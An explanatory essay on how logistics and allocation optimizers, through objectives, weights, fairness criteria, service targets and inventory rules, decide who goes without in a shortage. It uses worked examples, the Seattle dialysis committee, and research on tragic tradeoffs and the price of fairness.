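# How Logistics and Allocation Optimizers Decide Who Bears Scarcity

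## What is a tragic tradeoff, and how can software contain one?

Logistics and allocation software determines where limited goods and services go. Retailers use it to divide stock among shops, ambulance services to place their stations, and transplant authorities to rank patients waiting for organs. Much of it descends from linear programming, a method for finding the best plan within a set of limits. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) traces its rise to the Second World War, when mathematicians and economists in the United States and the Soviet Union worked on problems that ranged from wood production to the allocation of air forces. Such software mostly saves money when supply covers demand, but in a shortage its settings help determine who goes without.

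In October 2026 the World Food Programme, the United Nations' food aid agency, ran short of money in Gaza and cut assistance there by about a third as winter approached, according to Global Issues' *Gaza* (2026). Half a million people lose access to food aid, according to the agency's notice, *Funding cuts force WFP to drastically reduce lifesaving assistance in Gaza*.

A planner facing a cut of that size has several options. Giving everyone smaller rations keeps every family on the list but leaves the weakest with less than they need. Giving full rations to the hungriest requires someone to measure hunger and set a cutoff, and families who just miss it get nothing. Serving the places that are cheapest to reach feeds the most people per dollar but leaves out those who live at the end of bad roads. The planner can choose who goes short, but no option gives everyone enough food.

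### The parts of an optimizer

An optimizer is a program that searches the permitted plans for the one that scores best on a stated measure. Suppose a town has 800 hungry households and a nearby village has 400. Delivering a food parcel costs one unit of money in the town and two in the village, where the road is bad. Feeding everyone would cost 1,600 units, but the agency has only 1,000.

The decision variables are the quantities the planner controls, which here are *t*, the number of town households fed, and *v*, the number of village households fed. The constraints are the conditions every permitted plan must meet. Here, *t* + 2*v* cannot exceed 1,000, *t* cannot exceed 800 and *v* cannot exceed 400. The objective function is the formula the program maximizes or minimizes. If that formula is the number of households fed, *t* + *v*, the best plan feeds the whole town and 100 households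 in the village. The 300 households left unfed are all in the village. This result follows from the road and the decision to count every household equally, even though nobody instructed the program to short the village.

Planners often write the same problem with penalty costs, which the objective adds for each unit of demand left unmet or met late. The program then minimizes *p*(800 − *t*) + *q*(400 − *v*), where *p* is the penalty for an unfed household in the town and *q* the penalty for one in the village. Equal penalties give the same plan as before. Once *q* is more than twice *p*, the plan feeds the whole village but only 200 town households, and 600 in the town go without. Raising the ratio of *q* to *p* from 1.9 to 2.1 therefore moves the whole shortage from the village to the town. Other objectives, including several that incorporate some idea of fairness, would divide the parcels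 in still other ways.

A constraint can also protect people. Suppose the agency guarantees food to at least half the households in each place. The best plan then feeds 600 in the town and exactly 200 in the village, the fewest the guarantee allows. Laufer and colleagues regard this as typical. A developer who must include some rent-stabilized flats in a new tower will tend to include the minimum, because a constraint rules out some plans but gives no reason to prefer any of the rest. Laufer and colleagues also compare two ways of running a city's transport. Private operators can maximize profit while meeting a promised level of access for poor neighborhoods, or a public agency can maximize access within a budget. Access and money matter in both, but the service those neighborhoods get may differ enormously.

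Plenty of allocation software uses a priority score or a fixed rule and does no searching. A priority score is a number assigned to each claimant, based on things like age, test results or waiting time, and staff work down the list until the supply runs out. A fixed rule, such as "first come, first served" or "nobody over 45", may not need a score. Philip Bobbitt, an American legal scholar writing in Time during the COVID-19 pandemic, calls such devices "priority protocols", rules that put the preferred recipients in order, and he includes lotteries and auctions among them.

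Scores, rules and optimizers all turn a judgment about who matters more into a decision about who gets served, but they differ in how easily a person can find out why they were refused. Someone excluded by an age rule can read the rule, and someone with a low score can at least ask how the points add up. In an optimizer, one household's result depends on the costs and needs of all the others, so the reason it wasn't served may not be written down anywhere.

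### Routine, taboo and tragic tradeoffs

Most tradeoffs that optimizers make are harmless, such as using a little more fuel to save a little time. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes three kinds of tradeoff based on whether they involve sacred values, which a community treats as infinitely important and refuses to compare with ordinary goods. A routine tradeoff sets one ordinary good against another, such as money against a clean house. A taboo tradeoff sets an ordinary good against a sacred value, as when somebody puts a price on a vote or a child's life. A tragic tradeoff sets sacred values against each other, most plainly one life against another, so every option sacrifices something of grave moral importance.

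The psychologists tested the difference by having 228 people read about Robert, a hospital administrator. In some versions, Robert had to choose which of two desperately ill boys, five-year-old Johnny or a six-year-old, would get the only liver. In others, he had to choose between saving Johnny and spending the $1 million on equipment and doctors' salaries. The versions also differed in what he chose and whether he decided quickly and easily or after long thought.

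Moral outrage at Robert was 5.41 on a seven-point scale when he put the hospital's other needs ahead of Johnny, and 2.45 when he saved the boy. When two boys competed for the liver, outrage was about the same whether he picked Johnny (3.72) or the other boy (3.81). Taking longer to decide raised outrage from 3.23 to 4.48 when he was weighing money against a child, but lowered it from 4.37 to 3.18 when he was weighing one child against another.

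The drop is awkward for software because an optimizer settles a choice between two children in the same way, and at the same speed, as a choice between two pallets of paint. The result suggests that people expect the chooser to put some effort into a tragic choice. But the participants were judging a human administrator in a questionnaire, so it does not establish how people would judge a hospital that let a program choose. The ease of a decision is also a poor guide to what is at stake. In *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, Hanselmann and Tanner found that the difficulty of a decision and the distress it causes follow different patterns. This fits their suggestion that a sacred value can make a choice easier by ruling the tradeoff out.

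According to Tetlock's *Thinking the unthinkable* (2003), people often go along with a taboo tradeoff once somebody reframes it as routine or tragic. A penalty cost can reframe a tradeoff this way without any rhetoric. If the penalty is $50 for each missed delivery, a missed delivery of insulin costs the same as one of shampoo.

In *The Costs of Tragedy*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2000) separates the "obvious question", what to do, from the "tragic question", whether any available option is free of serious moral wrongdoing. She argues that cost-benefit analysis helps with the obvious question but cannot answer the tragic one, and often hides it by making it seem that there is nothing else to ask.

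Her point applies almost unchanged to optimizers. In the invented case, the program would report 900 households fed and label the plan optimal. The planner has to pick some plan, so asking the tragic question may not help the other 300. But Nussbaum argues that it draws attention to how a society might spare people such choices, or at least impose them less often. Here that would mean repairing the road or questioning the budget of 1,000 units, which the program was given as a fixed input.

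### How much to provide, and who receives it

Someone decided on that budget. *Tragic Choices* (1978), by Bobbitt and the Yale law professor Guido Calabresi, splits the allocation of scarce goods into two decisions. The first-order choice is how much to provide, such as how many ventilators to build or tests to produce. The second-order choice is who receives them. The World Food Programme (2026) plans to assist 91 million people in 2027 for just over $12 billion, a little over $130 a head. Donors make a first-order choice when they decide how much of that money to send, and if they send less, someone must make the second-order choice of which families lose their food.

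Robert's choice between Johnny and $1 million is about how much to provide, while his choice between Johnny and the other boy is about who receives it. Whoever sets a budget trades money against lives, which people find offensive even to contemplate, and leaves someone else to choose between lives. By the time an optimizer runs, the budget has become a constraint. Bobbitt observes in Time that societies tend to disguise choices that put a price on the priceless. Whether they should make those choices openly has long been disputed.

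New technology tends to multiply these choices. According to Kirkus Reviews' 1978 review of *Tragic Choices*, the book argues that the better a society gets at producing new goods, the more scarcity it is likely to face. Kidney dialysis is a good example.

### The Seattle committee

Until 1960 permanent kidney failure was always fatal, so nobody had to choose which patients to save. In March of that year a team led by Belding Scribner, a physician at the University of Washington, fitted a dying machinist with a U-shaped Teflon tube that let staff connect him to a dialysis machine repeatedly. He lived eleven more years (Sanford, 2010, *What Scribner Wrought*). The Seattle Artificial Kidney Center opened in January 1962 with three machines. Sanford puts its capacity at about nine patients, while University of Washington Magazine's *A stroke of genius saved countless lives with dialysis* gives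 a figure of 12 places for 60 patients who needed them.

Doctors first screened the patients for medical suitability. The county medical society had appointed seven unpaid citizens to choose among those who passed: a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labor leader and a surgeon. According to Alexander's (1962) report in *Life* magazine, the doctors gave them no guidelines. ("We really dumped it on them," one doctor said.) The committee seriously considered drawing straws, then settled on a list of factors that included age, sex, dependents, income, education, occupation and future potential. They admitted only residents of Washington State, whose taxes had helped to pay for the research. One member called that arbitrary too, but said they had to start somewhere.

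Alexander pieced together one meeting, with five candidates for two places, from the members' memories. A housewife from Walla Walla would have had to move to Seattle, which her husband could not afford. A chemist and an accountant were the best educated. The surgeon supported a small businessman because he took the man's active church membership as a sign of character. The labor leader thought a widow with three children would find a new husband more easily than a widow with six. After an hour and a half, the members chose the businessman and an aircraft worker with six children.

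Because the committee's grounds were in print, critics could attack them. In 1967 the legal scholars David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier charged that the committee measured human worth by a "middle-class suburban value system". They wrote that the Pacific Northwest was no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys. Alexander advised future candidates to father many children, throw away their money and fall ill when few others were dying of the same disease. The members kept their names secret and asked not to learn the patients' names, but the public still knew that seven people had made the choices and roughly why.

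The committee made fewer of the choices than its fame suggests. Christopher Blagg, a former director of the center, estimates that the committee considered 80 medically suitable cases between 1962 and 1967 and accepted 60, according to University of Washington Magazine's *UW dialysis innovation remains a life-saving loophole*. The medical criteria excluded far more people. Alexander reported that only one in 50 of the Americans dying of kidney disease each year counted as suitable candidates. In their medical briefing, the doctors also recommended refusing children, partly because a child might not grow on the diet and partly because taking children would mean turning away parents. The second reason is a judgment about whose death matters more rather than a medical one.

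The committee stopped choosing in 1971, when state money, private insurance and donations could cover every medically eligible patient whom doctors referred. The following year Congress extended Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans, to most people with permanent kidney failure. More money removed most of the need to choose among dialysis patients, which is the kind of remedy Nussbaum had in mind. By Sanford's figures, the kidney program cost $229 million for about 16,000 patients in 1974 and $23.9 billion for 437,000 in 2007.

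### Four ways to bury a choice

A buried choice is a value judgment fixed by a default, a proxy, an omission or a technical setting, without a decision by anyone accountable for it. No one can explain it the way the Seattle committee members could have explained why they favored a father of six.

- Default: a planning program arrives with the same penalty for every missed order, nobody changes it, and a clinic's order counts for no more than a toyshop's.
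- Proxy: an agency counts registered addresses in place of hungry households, and families who have fled their homes drop out of the count.
- Omission: a shirt company picks its textile supplier with a formula that contains only cost, and ends up buying from a factory with dangerous working conditions.
- Technical setting: an engineer lets the program stop at any plan within 2 percent of the best, and in the invented case 36 town households can lose parcels so that 18 in the village gain them.

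Laufer and colleagues use the shirt company example to make a point about blame. The omission was careless if the designer did not know about the factory, but deliberate if the designer knew, and in that case the formula may have served as an excuse. The formula would be identical either way, so an investigator needs evidence from outside the model about who knew what when they wrote it.

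## How does an objective function decide who goes without?

An objective function weighs one person's gain against another's loss, even when its designer has left nothing out. An example with two places and one scarce resource shows how.

A health agency is vaccinating a city and a village, each with 100 people who need a dose. The agency has plenty of vaccine but only 120 hours of delivery time. A city dose takes one hour to deliver and a village dose takes two, so reaching everyone would take 300 hours. If *x* is the number of doses delivered in the city and *y* the number in the village, a plan is permitted only if *x* + 2*y* is at most 120 and neither *x* nor *y* is above 100. The agency could deliver all 100 city doses if it served the city first, but it could deliver no more than 60 in the village even if it spent every hour there.

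The obvious objective is to maximize the total number of doses delivered, *x* + *y*. An hour in the city delivers a whole dose and an hour in the village delivers half of one, so the program meets the city's entire need first and assigns the remaining 20 hours to the village. The city gets 100 doses and the village gets 10, which leaves 90 people without a dose, all of them villagers.

### Why a weight flips the plan

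Suppose the agency's director finds this unfair and asks an analyst to reduce the village's loss by giving villagers more weight. The analyst adds a weight, *w*, and the objective becomes *x* + *wy*. As with the penalties for unfed households, the plan stays the same until *w* exceeds the ratio of the two delivery costs, which is again 2. The plan then jumps from 100 in the city and 10 in the village to 0 in the city and 60 in the village.

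No weight reliably produces a plan in between. At a weight of exactly 2, every plan from 100 and 10 to 0 and 60 that uses all the hours gets the same score, so the choice depends on how the software breaks ties. This happens because the permitted plans form a region with straight edges, and a linear objective, in which the hundredth dose counts as much as the first, always has a best plan at one of the corners. Penalty costs act as weights in commercial systems, so stock can shift abruptly between customers for the same reason.

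If the villagers are older and the disease kills them more often, an agency that wants to prevent deaths will weight each place's doses by the estimated risk of death, even if it has no special sympathy for the villagers. If the agency estimates that villagers are 1.9 times as likely to die, the village gets 10 doses, but if it estimates 2.1 times, the village gets 60. Epidemiologists' estimates could easily differ by more than that.

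### Objectives with diminishing returns

An objective produces the plans in between only if it counts an extra dose for less the more doses a place already has. Such an objective is concave. *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2021) surveys 19 fairness criteria, including a concave family called alpha-fairness, which is controlled by a single number, α. If *u* is the benefit a party receives (here, its doses), the objective adds up *u*^(1−α)/(1−α) over all the parties, or log *u* when α is 1. At α = 0, this is the total number of doses.

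The plan for any α follows from asking what one more hour would add. The slope of each party's term is *u*^(−α). An extra hour in the city delivers one dose and adds *x*^(−α), while an extra hour in the village delivers half a dose and adds ½*y*^(−α). If either were larger, moving an hour would raise the score, so at the best plan they are equal:

*x*^(−α) = ½*y*^(−α), so (*x*/*y*)^α = 2 and *x*/*y* = 2^(1/α).

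At α = 1 the city gets twice as many doses as the village, and since *x* + 2*y* = 120, the city gets 60 and the village gets 30. At α = 0.5 the ratio is four to one, and they get 80 and 20. As α grows, the ratio approaches one and the plan approaches 40 doses each. This is the max-min plan, which makes the worst-off place as well off as possible.

For any α below about 0.3, the formula's ratio would exceed ten to one and give the city more than the 100 doses it needs. The plan therefore stays at 100 and 10, so an analyst who sets α to 0.25 to make it a little fairer does not change the allocation.

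| Objective | City | Village | Total | Price of fairness | Price of efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total (α = 0) | 100 | 10 | 110 | 0% | 75% |
| Alpha-fair, α = 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 9% | 50% |
| Proportional fairness (α = 1) | 60 | 30 | 90 | 18% | 25% |
| Max-min (α → ∞) | 40 | 40 | 80 | 27% | 0% |
| Village weight above 2 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 45% | 100% |

The price of fairness is the share of the largest possible total that a plan gives up. Proportional fairness delivers 90 doses where 110 were possible, so its price of fairness is 20/110, or 18 percent. *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2012) defines a counterpart, the price of efficiency, as the share that the worst-off party loses compared with the most any plan could guarantee it. Here that guarantee is 40 doses, so if the worst-off village gets 10, the price of efficiency is 75 percent.

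Each step down the table, as far as max-min, gives a dose to ten more villagers and takes a dose from each of twenty people in the city, so the number who go without rises from 90 to 120. The mathematics does not determine which of these allocations to choose.

### What each rule commits a planner to

A planner who maximizes the total number of doses delivered treats every dose as worth the same wherever it goes. The best argument for this approach is that it leaves the fewest people without a vaccine. The weakness of the approach is that the villagers lose out because of their road, which doesn't affect how much they need a vaccine.

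The max-min rule comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people choosing a social order without knowing their own place in it would accept an inequality only if it made those at the bottom better off. Rawls meant his argument for designing institutions, and Chen and Hooker warn that the rule can have surprising results elsewhere. If the village road were so bad that a dose took 11 hours, max-min would deliver 10 doses to each place, although the city alone could have had 100. The rule can also waste resources. If the village could store only 15 doses, giving each place 15 would satisfy max-min and leave 75 of the 120 hours unspent. A stricter version, leximax, raises the worst-off party as far as possible, then the second worst-off, and so on. It would use those hours to bring the city up to 90.

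In this case, proportional fairness divides delivery time equally, spending 60 hours on each place to deliver 60 doses to the city and 30 to the village, whereas max-min equalizes the doses themselves. More generally, switching from the proportionally fair plan to any other permitted plan never produces total percentage gains larger than the total percentage losses. Moving from 60 and 30 to 80 and 20, for example, gives the city a third more and the village a third less.

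The rule also has a basis in bargaining theory. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash derived it for two parties from a short list of axioms, and later theorists showed that certain rational negotiations lead to it. But Chen and Hooker point out that the derivation rests on an axiom that arguably rules out comparing one person's benefit with another's, which judging fairness requires. The bargaining argument also depends on both sides having started from a fair position.

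Alpha-fairness amounts to an exchange rate. If the better-off place has *x* doses and the worse-off place has *y*, one more dose for the worse-off place makes up for the loss of (*x*/*y*)^α doses in the better-off one. If the city has twice as many doses as the village, a village dose is worth two city doses at α = 1 and four at α = 2. The agency could ask its board how many doses city residents should give up for one more in the village, which would be easier to answer than what α should be. Even so, Chen and Hooker see no obvious way to justify any particular value of α. They also found that when α is 1 or more, an equal division can score no better than a wildly unequal one. At α = 1, for example, 40 doses each gets the same score as 1 and 1,600. Supply limits often rule out such extremes, so this anomaly matters only for some problems.

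Some planners instead use a weighted sum of the total and the worst-off party's share, with weights 1 − λ and λ. This objective is also concave, but it is linear except for a kink where the two places have equal shares, so the agency's plan jumps from 100 and 10 to 40 and 40 as λ rises past 0.5.

A mixture can even set the weight without anyone choosing it. Chen and Hooker describe a food bank model by Eisenhandler and Tzur (2019) that multiplies the total by one minus the Gini coefficient, the standard measure of inequality. With two recipients, this equals the total minus half the gap between them. While the city is ahead, a village dose therefore counts three times as much as a city dose, although the formula has no explicit weight. The resulting plan is 40 and 40.

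### How a minimum becomes the amount delivered

An agency that does not want to choose α can still maximize total doses while guaranteeing the village at least 30. The city then gets 60 doses and the village 30, the same as under proportional fairness. As with the guaranteed food parcels, the village gets only the minimum, because each extra dose for the village would mean two fewer for the city.

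The two methods give the same plan only at 120 hours. If a donor pays for 40 more, proportional fairness gives the city 80 and the village 40, while the guarantee gives them 100 and 30, so the city gets the entire increase. With only 60 hours, proportional fairness gives the city 30 and the village 15, while the guarantee still gives the village 30 and leaves the city with nothing. Below 60 hours, no plan can meet the guarantee and the program finds no solution. Someone then has to decide, probably in a hurry, which promise to break. An agency that chooses a minimum should therefore test it against budgets well above and below the one it expects.

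### How high the price of fairness can go

Planners often want to know how much of the total benefit they will lose before they agree to a fair allocation. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis introduced the price of fairness, which is the share of the total lost, in 2011 and proved upper limits on it. If *n* parties share a resource, the price of proportional fairness is at most 1 − (2√*n* − 1)/*n*, and the price of max-min fairness is at most 1 − 4*n*/(*n* + 1)². For two parties, these limits are 8.6 percent under proportional fairness and 11.1 percent under max-min. They rise to 44 and 64 percent for nine parties, and to 81 and 96 percent for a hundred. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) lowers the two-party limit for proportional fairness from 8.6 to 6.7 percent.

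The city and the village easily exceed these limits, at 18 and 27 percent. The formulas assume that every party could get the same maximum benefit if the others got nothing, but the city could get 100 doses and the village only 60. Analysts commonly make the assumption true by rescaling each party's benefit as a fraction of its own maximum. According to *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, this is legitimate when the numbers express only each party's preferences, but not when they measure something real, such as years of life, minutes of delay or money.

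Rescaling changes how much a plan appears to reduce the total, even though the doses stay the same. As fractions of their maximums, the city's 60 doses are 0.6 and the village's 30 are 0.5, for a total of 1.1. The plan of 100 and 10 scores about 1.17. On that scale, proportional fairness lowers the total by 5.7 percent, which is below the limit, instead of 18 percent. Both figures are correct, so someone arguing for the fairer plan could quote the smaller one and an opponent the larger.

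*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* also gives limits on the price of fairness when the parties' maximums differ. For maximums of 100 and 60, the limit under proportional fairness is 20 percent, slightly above the agency's price of fairness under that rule. Another rule, Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining, gives every party the same fraction of the most it could have had. Here each gets about 55 percent, or 54.5 doses for the city and 32.7 for the village, and the price of fairness is 20.7 percent. That equals the limit for this rule, so the example is a worst case.

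The rule may suit wage negotiations, where both sides can see an equal concession as fair. Chen and Hooker doubt that it suits medicine, since it could give people with colds the same fraction of their potential health as people with kidney failure. In the agency's case, the rule counts the bad road against the villagers twice, because the road raises the cost of each dose and also lowers the maximum that defines their fair share.

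Bertsimas and his co-authors extended the limits to every value of α and suggested using them to choose one. For four parties with equal maximums, they conclude that a manager should consider only values between roughly 0.5 and 2, or one of the extremes. Above 2, they argue, the further loss of efficiency is so small that the manager might as well adopt max-min. Even so, going from α = 2 to max-min in the example changes who gets a dose. About five more villagers get one and about ten people in the city lose theirs, which lowers the total from about 85 to 80.

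Bertsimas and colleagues tried the approach on air traffic. When bad weather cuts capacity, the US Federal Aviation Administration rations landing and takeoff slots according to the original schedule. Researchers had proposed programs that would reduce total delay by close to 10 percent, but by 2012 the agency had adopted none of them, partly because nobody had addressed how the airlines would share the gains. Bertsimas and colleagues compared objectives using records of about 4,000 flights by four airlines on days of severe weather. Minimizing total delay cut it by roughly 10 percent, but some airlines gained nothing. Under max-min, all four gained almost equally, with a fairly small loss of efficiency.

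They recommend choosing α from the theoretical limits rather than from past data, because airlines would fight over which days to include. That is a sensible way to get rivals to agree in advance. But the limits describe the worst case, so they may greatly overstate how much efficiency would be lost on an ordinary day and make planners needlessly wary of fairness.

### Thresholds in plain units

Two further objectives replace α with a threshold, Δ, in the same units as the benefit. Williams and Cookson proposed them for two people in 2000, and Chen and Hooker describe versions for any number of people. They consider Δ easier to interpret than α.

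Under an equity threshold, the planner maximizes the total until the gap between the two places reaches Δ. Beyond that, extra doses for the better-off place add nothing to the score. A threshold of 30 gives the city 60 doses and the village 30, and a threshold of 60 gives them 80 and 20. An official could explain the 30-dose threshold at a public meeting by saying that the city may get at most 30 more doses than the village.

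A utility threshold keeps allocations equal unless that would reduce the total too much. If the gap between the two amounts is at most Δ, the score is twice the smaller amount plus Δ, and otherwise it is the total. The plan of 40 and 40 scores 80 + Δ, and the plan of 100 and 10 scores 110. Equality therefore wins whenever Δ is above 30, the number of doses lost by dividing them equally. This makes Δ easy to interpret, but the allocation again jumps suddenly. A threshold of 29 leaves the village with 10 doses, and one of 31 gives it 40. Chen and Hooker recommend the equity threshold for traffic management, telecommunications and disaster recovery. They recommend the utility threshold where equity is the first concern, as in health care, so a vaccine agency that followed their advice would be using the rule that has this jump.

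With three or more parties, both rules can ignore people who are badly off but not the worst off. Suppose the utility threshold is 30 and a hamlet that can never receive more than 5 doses joins the scheme. Whether the village gets 10 doses or 35, it is within 30 of the hamlet, so the formula counts it as having 5. To fix this, Chen and Hooker solve a series of problems that gives priority to the worst-off party, then the next, and so on. They report much better results in a health care problem and in one about earthquake shelters, where some neighborhoods were far from every possible site.

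### What happens to things the formula omits

All of these objectives count the village in some way. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when an objective leaves out something that matters. In its model, a person cares about a set of attributes of the world but gives a program a reward function that depends on only some of them. The paper establishes necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimizing any such incomplete reward function indefinitely makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low.

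Suppose the agency's formula counts only city doses and 120 people in the city need one. Every hour spent in the village could have raised the score in the city, so the highest-scoring plan delivers 120 doses to the city and none to the village. Omitting the village from the formula leaves it with nothing because the two places compete for the same hours and nothing guarantees the village a share. If the vans had to pass through the village anyway and could serve it without using extra hours, dropping it would not raise the score. If only 100 people in the city needed a dose, 20 hours would be left over, and the village could get 10 doses or none without affecting the score.

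Utility can become "arbitrarily low" only if gains elsewhere do not make up for the loss, and if either the omitted attribute can keep getting worse or losing the last of it counts as unboundedly bad. The village cannot receive fewer than zero doses, so the harm is limited if every lost dose counts equally. A weekly delivery plan with a fixed budget also does not optimize indefinitely. For logistics, the result is useful for showing that a better program makes an omission worse, because it finds more ways to trade whatever the formula leaves out for whatever it counts.

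Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that outcomes can improve if the reward function can refer to the full state of the world, or if the person can revise it over time. The agency could revise its function after reviewing each round of deliveries with people from both places, before it runs the program again.

A formula can also go wrong by including too much. In a constructed example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a program can stay at an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards something else, or go on to a terminal goal. The terminal goal brings a very large reward, followed by a long spell in an ordinary state. If the formula gives even a little credit for the instrumental goal, the program that maximizes its average score stays there permanently. The example is extreme, but it suggests caution about giving credit for doses in a regional depot when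 the aim is to vaccinate people.

### Choices made outside the formula

Laufer and colleagues trace values through four stages of an optimization project: modeling, measurement, computing and application. They list six problems that designers may neglect. One, misspecified values, covers the omissions above and goals that a designer has wrongly turned into constraints. The other five can change who gets a dose even if everyone agrees on the objective.

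Decision boundaries determine what the program may change and what it must take as given. The agency's program can move hours between places but cannot repair the road. A boundary in time can create a feedback loop. If the agency estimates next month's need from this month's deliveries, the next plan lists a village that received 10 doses as needing 10, and the shortage disappears from the data. Laufer and colleagues add that defining the decision this way avoids asking who is in control and whether they should be.

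A model with a single decision-maker leaves out other people's goals. For example, the city's health office might exaggerate its need by reporting 120 people instead of 100. Under the largest-total objective, the village would then lose its last 10 doses to the city, but under proportional fairness nothing would change, because the city would get fewer than 100 doses anyway. An agency that suspects claimants of exaggerating therefore has a reason besides fairness to prefer proportional fairness.

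The result also depends on who counts as a party. In *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, Chen and Hooker (2022) make this choice an explicit step before anyone selects a formula. When a bank decides on mortgages, for example, the parties might be the applicants, the bank, its stockholders or the wider community. The agency treated two places as its parties. If it treated the 200 people as the parties, max-min would rank all plans equally, because every possible plan leaves someone without a dose. A lottery would make the rule useful again by giving each person the same 40 percent chance of a dose.

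Measurement errors can also determine who goes without. Laufer and colleagues describe a delivery company that assumes its trucks have constant fuel efficiency because that is easier than measuring the effects of speed and traffic lights. The agency similarly assumes an average of two hours per village dose. If rain raises that to three, the plan of 60 city doses and 30 village doses needs 150 hours instead of 120. Teams that serve the city first will deliver all 60 doses there and run out of time after 20 in the village. The village would miss 10 doses because it was served second, but the agency's records would show a fair plan and bad weather.

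The method used to compute a plan can also change who goes without. A relaxation replaces a hard problem with an easier one that permits more plans. If doses come in boxes of 20, for example, an analyst may let the program divide boxes and then round the answer down, which turns the village's 10 doses into none. Approximation methods can return a plan that falls short of the best one, as the 2 percent stopping rule did for the food parcels. A method that guarantees at least 90 percent of the largest total could give the village anything from 0 to 21 doses. Laufer and colleagues object to using such methods without reporting how far from the best plan the result may be. For allocation, analysts should also report how much each party's share could vary within that distance.

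Finally, showing that a plan is optimal does not justify carrying it out, because every plan in the table is optimal for some objective, including the one that leaves the city with nothing. An official who defends 100 and 10 as the optimal plan has told the villagers only that the calculation was correct. To answer them, the official would have to explain why the agency judged plans by total doses, who decided that, and why it had 120 hours available.

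## Who loses when an inventory system runs short?

The vaccine agency knew how many people needed a dose before it planned its deliveries. Shops, wholesalers and hospitals usually have to buy stock before they know how much people will want, so they decide in advance, knowingly or not, how often they will run out.

Operations researchers call the simplest version of this decision the newsvendor problem, after a seller who buys newspapers in the morning and cannot return the unsold ones at night. Each customer who leaves without a paper costs the seller *b*, the shortage cost, which is usually the lost profit. Each unsold paper costs the seller *h*, the surplus cost, which is usually what the seller paid for it.

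Suppose the seller has settled on some number of papers and is considering one more. Let *F* be the probability that the papers already in the order will be enough. With probability 1 − *F* somebody will want the extra paper, and buying it saves *b*. With probability *F* nobody will, and buying it wastes *h*. The seller should keep adding papers until the expected saving equals the expected waste:

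*b*(1 − *F*) = *hF*, so *F* = *b*/(*b* + *h*).

The best chance of having enough is therefore the shortage cost divided by the sum of the shortage and surplus costs.

### Why cheap drugs and small hospitals run out first

A pharmacy pays $20 a vial for each of two drugs and throws away unsold vials at the end of each week. Weekly demand for each drug averages 100 vials and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30. One drug sells for $200, so a missed sale costs the pharmacy $180, and the rule gives 180/200, or a 90 percent chance of having enough. The other sells for $25, so a missed sale costs $5, and the rule gives 5/25, or a 20 percent chance.

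The pharmacy therefore stocks 138 vials of the expensive drug and 75 of the cheap one. It runs out of the expensive drug one week in ten and the cheap one four weeks in five. On average, about 1 percent of demand for the expensive drug goes unmet, compared with 29 percent for the cheap one. The calculation would be the same if the expensive drug treated baldness and the cheap one treated leukemia. To protect both equally, someone would have to enter $180 as the shortage cost of the cheap drug, and the pharmacy's accounts contain no such figure.

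Something similar happens further up the supply chain. Doctors prescribe cisplatin and carboplatin, two old chemotherapy drugs, for up to 20 percent of cancer patients. Greenwood (2026), in *Why There's a Shortage of Chemotherapy Drugs*, attributes the recurring shortages of both to hospitals paying so little for them that few companies can afford to make them. Whether to make a drug at all is a bigger decision than how many vials to stock, but a patient's need affects both decisions only through the seller's margin.

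Small sites also do worse because their demand varies more relative to its average. Suppose a city hospital uses an average of 900 bags of intravenous fluid a week and a rural hospital uses 10. If patients arrive independently of one another, weekly demand typically varies by about the square root of its average, which is 30 bags for the city hospital and about 3 for the rural one. A distributor that stocks enough to cover each hospital's demand in 90 percent of weeks would hold 938 bags for the city hospital and 14 for the rural one. Both run out in one week out of ten, but the rural hospital then falls short by a much larger share of what it needs. Over time, 1.5 percent of its demand goes unmet, compared with 0.16 percent for the city hospital.

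Three more bags would give the rural hospital the same level of service as the city. The newsvendor rule would produce that larger stock only if the distributor treated a missing bag there as about 70 times as bad as a surplus one, instead of nine times. This means weighting a rural shortage nearly eight times as heavily as an urban one, which might surprise a manager who thought that using the same setting everywhere was neutral.

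### What a service target leaves open

Companies often set a service target instead of guessing what shortages cost. A common target is the fill rate, the share of demand that a supplier meets straight from stock.

Suppose the city hospital and ten small rural hospitals of equal size together need 1,000 bags a week from the distributor. A target of 95 percent for the whole network allows the distributor to leave 50 bags undelivered. If rural deliveries cost more, the cheapest plan withholds all 50 from the rural hospitals. They get half of what they need, the city gets everything, and the monthly report shows a fill rate of 95 percent. With a target of 95 percent at each site, the distributor could short the city by 45 bags and each rural hospital by half a bag. The total shortage is the same, but the distributor loses the savings from skipping the long drives.

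Suppliers can also hold stock back for customers they consider more important. Suppose ordinary customers order early in the week and dialysis clinics order late. The distributor assigns a penalty of 10 to each bag an ordinary customer goes without and 40 to each bag a clinic goes without. Selling a bag to an ordinary customer avoids a penalty of 10 for certain, while keeping it avoids a penalty of 40 only if a clinic needs it. The distributor should therefore keep the bag whenever the chance of a clinic needing it is above one in four.

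If the clinics' demand averages 40 bags with a standard deviation of 10, that means holding back 47. An ordinary customer who asks for a bag when only 47 remain gets nothing. In an average week, seven of the reserved bags go unused. Airlines use the same arithmetic to keep seats for business travelers who book late. The method works well if the penalties reflect the harm a shortage causes, but a supplier could just as easily use it to reserve stock for whoever signed the largest contract.

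### Where the choices sit in commercial software

SAP sells planning software to manufacturers and distributors. SAP's *Prioritization of Customer Demands and Demands with High Volume* describes how a planner sorts demands into penalty cost groups, for example by customer, and gives each group one penalty for non-delivery and another for delay. The optimizer then tends to cover the groups with the highest penalties first. SAP suggests using this for "important customers". A planner can also tie the penalty to the size of the demand to favor high volumes, which would put small hospitals at a further disadvantage.

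For a profit-oriented plan, the planner can enter actual product prices as the penalties. That suits a company that sells garden furniture, but if a drug maker did it, and both of the pharmacy's drugs came off the same production line, a missed vial of the cheaper drug would count an eighth as much as a missed vial of the more expensive one. The optimizer can then propose reserving factory capacity for the demands it ranked higher, which carries the ranking into the production schedule.

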